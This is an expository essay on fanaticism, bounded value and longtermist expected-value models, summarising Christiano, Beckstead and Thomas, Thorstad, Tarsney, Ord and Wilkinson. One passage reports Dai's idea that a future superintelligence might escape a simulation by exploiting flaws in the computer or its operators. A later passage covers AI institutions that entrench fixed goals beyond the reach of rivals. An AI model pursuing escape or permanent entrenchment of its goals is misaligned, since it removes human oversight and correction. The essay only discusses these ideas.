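Someone who thinks value is unlimited could reply that no real gamble is like this. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that unbounded value is harmless as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, if a good worth 2ⁿ has a probability of about 1/4ⁿ, the expected value is finite. Christiano replied that our actual uncertainty is already like Lin's ticket, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people in the universe. That is plausible because a vast number can be easy to describe, as 10^(10¹⁰) is, and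 it is hard to justify giving every hypothesis involving such a number a probability small enough to offset its size. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for anyone still committed to unbounded value is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

None of these results rules out a single infinite good above all finite ones. Christiano describes a ranking with three outcomes, free of contradiction, in which the option with the higher chance of the infinite good always ranks higher and the finite good only breaks ties. Russell and Isaacs also find their principle compatible with infinite utilities. The trouble comes from an endless sequence of ever better outcomes. Someone could therefore put a ceiling on the value of finite lives, value an endless life infinitely more, and be a consistent fanatic about endless life.

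### Infinity obsession

Beckstead and Thomas call someone infinity-obsessed if they prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Recklessness leads to infinity obsession. A reckless person prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of some vast but finite life to a guaranteed hundred years. An endless life is better than a vast finite one, so they must also prefer the same chance of an endless life to the hundred years. Under a further principle that most theorists accept, they should always choose whichever option gives the higher chance of the infinite payoff, however much finite good they lose.

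This might make little practical difference. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the assumption that the acts that do most for a finite future also do most for an infinite one, which Bostrom calls an empirical stabilising assumption. A flourishing civilisation would be well placed to discover how to achieve infinite value, if that is possible. But the reasons for ordinary decisions would become very strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live until someone discovers how to make your life endless, and the suffering caused by lung cancer would hardly matter.

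The assumption could also fail later. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is unattainable. They can use their resources to build a finite utopia or to research infinite payoffs. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will devote nearly everything to the research, even as they grow more certain that it will fail, and never build the utopia. Under a cosmological constant, this would waste irreplaceable energy.

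### Universes larger than ours

In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Wei Dai (2014) applied similar reasoning to universes other than our own, imagining different moral views bargaining before anyone knew how much computation the universe would allow. A view that values sheer quantity would have traded influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. If our universe is small by that standard, perhaps we should act as though that deal had been made and give other values priority here.

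In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai considered how we might affect the larger universes directly. Our universe might be a simulation running in one with far greater resources. Our descendants might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out of kindness or because they wanted company. Dai proposed that a future superintelligence could use some of our universe's resources to look for such ways out. If value grows in proportion to computation, even a tiny chance of success could justify the search. One observer in our universe can process at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. If a richer universe allowed 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a one in 10⁸⁸⁰ chance of gaining control of it would be worth as much as everything we could do here.

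Dai was unsure whether this argument repeats the mistake in Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward that you can't rule out. Dai's advice is more modest than handing over the wallet, since it only asks us to become wise enough to work out what to do. That advice is itself a stabilising assumption, because growing wiser is useful whatever the universe is like. But Dai acknowledges that no experiment could correct a philosophical mistake about the later search. An attempt to escape could just as easily lead the simulators to switch us off, and we have no evidence about which response is more likely.

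### Does a ceiling solve the problem?

A ceiling on value prevents fanaticism only if it covers infinite futures as well as finite ones. If the best endless future is worth 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds at most a billionth. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* describes a simple version, which adds up everyone's welfare and then applies a bounded function to the total. This version works for any gamble over finite populations but not for populations that are actually infinite. A universe that already contains infinite welfare is at the ceiling, so no finite change we make affects its value, and the problem of paralysis returns.

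A ceiling on value doesn't stop small probabilities from dominating some choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful, though a conspiracy might have hidden a terrible one. One policy would slightly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would give the same benefit to one person in a thousand, and only if the conspiracy was real. Suppose the chance of a conspiracy is one in a million, a good past contributed 50N and a bad one nothing. On the function above, the second policy scores about a million times higher, because a benefit adds far more value when the total is low. Leaders who followed this function would neglect nearly everyone because of an improbable theory about history.

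Nor can we be certain that value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we treat uncertainty about ethics in the same way as uncertainty about facts, our overall preferences should follow a weighted sum of the theories we find possible:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Suppose we add up the value that each moral theory assigns to an outcome, weighted by how likely we think the theory is. If every weight is positive and even one theory sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit. Even someone who is nearly sure that value is bounded should then be reckless. One way out is to follow only the theory you find most likely, but this means ignoring the others even when that theory is indifferent between the options. A better response is to doubt that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about a horse race.

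### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest form of this rule fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. An even chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but we can divide it into the exact ways those years could go, each with a probability far below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. This version still needs a cut-off, and if that is one in 100,000, a slightly higher chance of a large enough good can still outweigh any certain good. Also, 10¹⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off count for less than one life with a probability just above it.

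Any probability cut-off high enough to exclude speculative projects may also exclude ordinary precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to dismiss mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also dismissing seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Suppose a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving your life on any given trip. If you ignore every chance below one in a million, you will never wear it. Over 50,000 trips, this gives you about a 0.5 per cent chance of an avoidable death. You could avoid this by judging all the trips together, but you would then need to decide which choices to group.

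Sandberg and Manheim propose a more principled cut-off, which excludes only hypotheses so improbable that no evidence could ever make them believable. They need a minimum probability to guarantee that value is finite, and they concede that the idea is "conceptually fraught". But their limit, one over the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, is too low to prevent the problems in this debate. On their figure of 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe, it would be about one in 10^(2.5 × 10¹²¹), and Omega's customer could make 6 × 10¹²⁷ trades before reaching it. Many hypotheses about infinite futures are also far more probable than this limit. The dispute over dark energy leaves a real chance that the horizon will recede for ever, and new observations could raise or lower that chance. People living in such a future could never confirm that it was endless, since each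 of them would be finitely old, but they could have good evidence for a theory that implied it.

Another response is to stop looking for a rule. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that we can sometimes violate it without being irrational. A reader of *The Lifespan Dilemma* similarly advised stopping at an arbitrary step, since human motives don't fit on one consistent scale. This gives up on explaining which trade is a mistake, but it works well enough for the person facing Omega. Someone who stops after 1,000 trades still has a 79.92 per cent chance of survival and a lifespan far beyond anything physics allows. But they have to turn down an offer that looks as good as those they accepted, as the owner of an ever-growing fund must when she finally spends it.

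## When does the very long run decide which choice is better?

Even a finite future could be so large that a slight improvement in its prospects outweighs anything we can do for people alive now, so the case for putting the distant future first doesn't have to rely on infinite value. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suppose a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion. If a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids halved this century's one-in-a-million risk of extinction by asteroid, it would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

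This result depends on four conditions. Civilisation must survive other dangers, the effect of the act must last, the amount at stake must be large or growing, and we must be able to predict which act will help. Each condition can change the answer by many powers of ten.

### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century of civilisation has value v, and each century brings the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

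v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this is only 4v. At 0.1 per cent it is 999v.

Suppose we could remove this century's risk and leave all later risks as they are. Civilisation would then be certain to reach the end of the century, so every term in the sum would lose one factor of (1 − r), and the total would become v/r. The gain is

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v,

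whatever r is. At 20 per cent the future's value rises from 4v to 5v, and at 0.1 per cent it rises from 999v to 1,000v. A higher risk makes it more likely that civilisation needs saving this century, but it also shortens the future that follows, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv.

On this model, protecting civilisation for a century is never worth more than one century of civilisation. That is still billions of lives, but a project that removes a trillionth of the century's risk is worth only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. The asteroid system also looks much less attractive, because if the total risk is 20 per cent a century, it saves an expected 25,000 lives at $800,000 each. A civilisation under constant risk has a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting a billion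 years only if that risk is below about one in 1.4 million per century. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at one in six.

Longer-lasting protection helps less than we might expect. If an act reduces the risk by a fraction f in every future century, it is worth

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

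A constant risk works like a discount rate. At 20 per cent a century, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about 11 per cent of its value, because that is the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. For a benefit ten thousand years away, the chance is about two in ten billion. Thorstad points out that sceptics about the distant future therefore don't need pure time discounting, which many philosophers reject.

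### If the danger passes

Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of the safe future, so it can be very large. For a 10 per cent cut in a risk of 20 per cent, Thorstad's formula gives these values:

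| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The danger therefore has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century, and an engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers. Political unity would make governments care about more people, but several nations already contain at least 5 per cent of humanity, so for their governments the number would grow at most twentyfold.

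Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his economic model, the risk can fall towards zero if society divides its resources in the best way. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a machine that deflects asteroids from Earth could push them towards it. And countries have a motive to let others pay for protection.

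These objections show that the danger might not pass, but even if it probably won't, the expected value of reducing risk now can be very large. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that a large future loses its importance only if we are extremely confident that the risk will never fall to nearly zero. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a 1 per cent chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 160v, almost all of it from the unlikely case. The value would fall to v only if we put the chance of lasting safety at about one in 16,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

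The same article discusses the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of extinction, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. If the risk is constant, Stern's figure gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a tenth of it gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year. That is much closer to the lower figure than to Stern's, because most of the expected years come from the case in which the lower figure is correct.

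Thorstad's model therefore shows that a high risk this century is not enough to make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. The value could still be large, because it depends on the chance of lasting safety, which nobody has a good way to measure.

### How fast can the stakes grow?

The value of a century may also rise as civilisation expands. But growth can't continue at a steady percentage over very long periods, as economists often assume it does. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that 2 per cent annual growth for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10⁸⁶⁰. Even if people instantly turned the whole mass of the Milky Way into humans, each producing as much a year as the whole world does today, the return on everything humanity could invest now would average only about 0.1 per cent a year over that period.

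Because nothing travels faster than light, a civilisation can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light years in t years. The sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so if matter is spread evenly, doubling the time gives access to eight times as much of it. Output must therefore eventually grow more slowly than any fixed percentage rate, unless people learn to get ever more value from the same matter. Over billions of years, the accelerating expansion of space stops even cubic growth.

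Cubic growth also depends on every settled place continuing to produce value, as a planet with a permanent population would. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, notes that if each place instead supplies a fixed stock of materials that settlers use up on arrival, the yearly value grows only as t². New supplies then come only from the surface of the expanding sphere.

Faster growth makes a low risk much more important. If civilisation has a constant hazard rate h and produces value at a steady rate, the expected total is proportional to 1/h. If it grows as t³, the expected total is proportional to

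∫₀^∞ t³e^(−ht) dt = 6/h⁴.

Halving the hazard rate doubles the total if there is no growth and multiplies it by 16 if growth is cubic. A lower hazard rate lengthens the future and also gives civilisation more time to grow to the size at which each year is worth most.

Thorstad's figures for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk show the same pattern:

| Growth in value per century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
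|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| As the square of time | 4.5v | about 50,000v |
| As the cube of time | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Rapid growth can therefore make preventing extinction astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who think the continuing risk is low. Thorstad also warns that expansion has to begin soon. If it is delayed by many dangerous centuries, civilisation will probably not survive long enough to expand.

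### When the effect of an act fades

An act can lose its importance even if civilisation survives. A later government may repeal a good law, or someone else would have passed the same law anyway. Suppose that this happens at a rate d per year. With cubic growth, the expected benefit of the act is proportional to

6/(h + d)⁴.

If the hazard rate is one in a million a year and d is one in 10,000, the benefit is about 100 million times smaller than if the effect never faded. Making civilisation still safer would then hardly increase the act's benefit, because its effect would disappear long before civilisation did.

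Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a more detailed version of this model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on extinction risks would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney chooses mostly cautious figures for the research:

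- If everyone worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two-trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- Earth continues to support 6 billion years of healthy life each year.
- People begin to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people.
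- Nothing has any value after 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out.

The expected benefit is

p ∫ (E + S × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the added chance of survival, E is the value produced on Earth each year, S is the value produced around each settled star and n(t) is the number of settled stars. The rate r covers every kind of event that would cancel the difference the money made. One kind is a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway. The other is the appearance of a replacement, such as a new intelligent species on Earth or settlers from another part of the universe, who would have filled the gap if humanity had died out.

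The results below give the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes. Tarsney assumes that civilisation ends within 500 million years if people stay on Earth.

| Chance per year of a cancelling event | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

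If people settle the stars, the research is better when the yearly chance is below about one in 7,400. If they stay on Earth, the chance must be below about one in 83 million. That seems very hard to achieve, but the threshold depends heavily on cautious assumptions. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion increase in the chance of survival, and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, a chance of 0.6 per cent a year would be low enough.

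Even when the distant future determines which choice is better, the period that matters may be shorter than the size of the universe suggests. At a rate of one in 100,000 a year, 99 per cent of the benefit comes in about the first million years.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose we give the settlement of the stars only a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, give a cancelling rate of one in a million or less only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The research is still worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. But almost all of that advantage depends on a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ that both unlikely assumptions are true and the money makes the difference to survival. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has reason to distrust the result, even though it involves no infinite value. Tarsney adds that we would not need to rely on such tiny probabilities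 if we thought $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten million and found the other assumptions more likely than not.

### Does the value of a change depend on when the future ends?

Ord draws civilisation's value per year as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. He describes four simple ways to change it:

- An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, so that people reach every later stage a year sooner, for example.
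- A speed-up compresses the curve, so that what would have taken 101 years takes 100, and what would have taken 1,010 takes 1,000.
- A gain adds a fixed amount to every future year, as the permanent preservation of a great work of art might.
- An enhancement raises every future year by the same proportion.

The value of advancements and speed-ups also depends on what causes the end. If the sun burns out, faster progress doesn't change the end date, so people spend longer at the later stages of progress. If progress itself leads to a fatal technology, faster progress brings the end sooner, along with everything else.

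Suppose the future lasts a million years, and civilisation produces 1 unit of value a year now, 12 a year at the end and 10 a year on average.

| Change | End date stays fixed | End comes sooner with progress | If the future lasts twice as long, with a fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Speed-up of 1% | +19,800 | −99,000 | +39,600 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | +100,000 | no effect on the end date | +200,000 |
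| Enhancement of 1% | +100,000 | no effect on the end date | +200,000 |

If the end date is fixed, an advancement in effect replaces one year at today's level with one at the final level. The difference is 11 units, however long the future lasts. If the end also comes a year earlier, civilisation loses a year at today's level. The other three changes become more valuable in a longer future.

Ord doubts that many changes are permanent, because most improvements would have come later anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Preventing extinction is more likely to have a permanent effect, since nobody can reverse extinction. In the example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 100,000 units, as much as the enhancement. Even raising it by one in a million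 adds 10 units, almost as much as bringing all progress forward by a year.

Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He estimated that the average star could power computers running the equivalent of 10²⁵ human lives at a time. With 10¹³ stars in our supercluster, each century's delay in settling them would lose about 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future's value, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the value would otherwise last for a billion years at a steady rate, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1 per cent of it.

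The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. If civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year, it has about a 1 per cent chance of ending during a delay of 10,000 years, which cancels the benefit. It would almost certainly end during a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's argument is convincing for delays of a few years or decades that make civilisation safer, but it doesn't justify waiting millions of years while the danger continues.

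### How long could values and institutions last?

If only extinction had permanent effects, the distant future would matter mainly to people who think preventing extinction is good. Greaves and colleagues compare history to a golf ball that the wind blows around a green. The ball's position is hard to predict while it rolls, but once it falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole. They suggest the goals of advanced AI systems could be another, because these systems might make important decisions for governments and could outlast any one machine if people kept copying their code.

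Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed this argument in 2022, holding that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed set of goals without error and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI institution could restore a damaged member from a stored copy, or consult an old copy about what its founders meant. If no rival were strong enough to overthrow it, the institution would outlast its original members without losing its goals.

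Exact storage is the easiest part of this to defend. Suppose each copy of a record has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong before the next inspection. If errors are independent and inspectors correct each digit by majority vote, three copies reduce the chance of failure to about three in a million, and eleven reduce it to about five in 10¹⁶.

But an exact copy of a goal doesn't guarantee that an institution will always apply it in the same way. A rule about protecting persons could have very different effects once people could merge or copy their minds, and the founders' stored views might not cover this. The institution would also have to prevent rivals from emerging across many star systems, where messages take years to arrive. These are reasons to doubt that institutions would last for trillions of years, but some might still last far longer than any have so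 far.

In a 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argued that choices made this century could have lasting effects even without extinction. But for this to make a present act important, what would have happened without the act must also be lasting. If people would have adopted the same good values a century later, adopting them now gains only a century. Tarsney thinks that later generations can undo most reforms of values and institutions more easily than they could undo extinction, or can make the same reforms themselves if we don't. The cancelling rate for such reforms may therefore be much higher.

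Even when lasting change is possible, we may not know how to achieve it. A constitution must be strong enough to resist bad leaders but flexible enough to cope with new circumstances, and nobody knows which combination would last for 10,000 years. Tarsney notes that political forecasters do poorly even over a few years, and that there are hardly any known examples of people predicting the effects of their choices centuries ahead. Tarsney thinks we lack knowledge more than power. Someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

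As in Rita's case, an act's random side effects can cancel out in expectation. But for the very long run to favour one choice, some part of the act's effect on it must be predictable, and a long future doesn't make it so. If an attempt to secure good values for ever is just as likely to secure bad values that would do as much harm as the good ones would do good, its expected benefit is zero however long the future lasts.

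### Can moral theory rule out the long run in advance?

Some critics think these calculations are unnecessary because the distant future could outweigh the present only on a questionable moral theory such as utilitarianism. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *How to neglect the long term* that this position has implications that are hard to accept. He compares two acts. The first would certainly improve the lives of everyone alive now. The second has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving the far future, and would also change which people are born later. Critics who reject long-run reasoning on principle have to say that the second act can never be better, no matter how many future people it might help or how much it might help them.

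Wilkinson begins with a case without risk. One person is alive now and two will live later. Each has a welfare of either 1 or 0, where 0 means a life that is merely okay.

| | Present person | Future person A | Future person B | Future person C | Future person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | never exists | never exists |
| Help the future | 0 | never exists | never exists | 1 | 1 |
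| Rearranged future | 1 | 1 | 0 | never exists | never exists |

Anonymity implies that the rearranged outcome is as good as helping the future, because each contains two lives at 1 and one at 0. Pareto implies that the rearranged outcome is better than helping the present, because it is better for A and worse for nobody. If "better than" is transitive, helping the future is better than helping the present. A critic must reject anonymity, Pareto or transitivity, or accept that the future should sometimes come first.

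Wilkinson shows that anonymity can be replaced with a weaker assumption, that we can always compare two outcomes with the same number of people. So someone who is willing to reject anonymity because they think we owe more to people who already exist must still call some such outcomes incomparable, or give up Pareto or transitivity.

Suppose each future person could have either a welfare of 1 for certain or a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2,000 and otherwise 0. The gamble gives each of them an expected welfare of 2, and the present person's prospects are the same either way. Assume that a gamble with a higher expected welfare is better for a person, and that an option is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. Then the gamble is better than the certainty and, by transitivity, better than helping the present. Someone who puts a ceiling on the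 world's total value can resist this step, but only by preferring the certain outcome even though the gamble gives every future person a better prospect.

Helping the future usually changes how many people live as well as who they are, most obviously when it prevents extinction. Wilkinson extends several of his results to such cases with one further assumption, that adding an extremely happy person doesn't make the world worse.

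These results don't show that anyone alive today can do something with a one-in-a-thousand chance of greatly improving the far future. Wilkinson concludes that critics would do better to argue about the facts than to reject long-run reasoning on principle. Thorstad argues about the facts in his work on risk, granting his opponents both the total view and the use of expected value.
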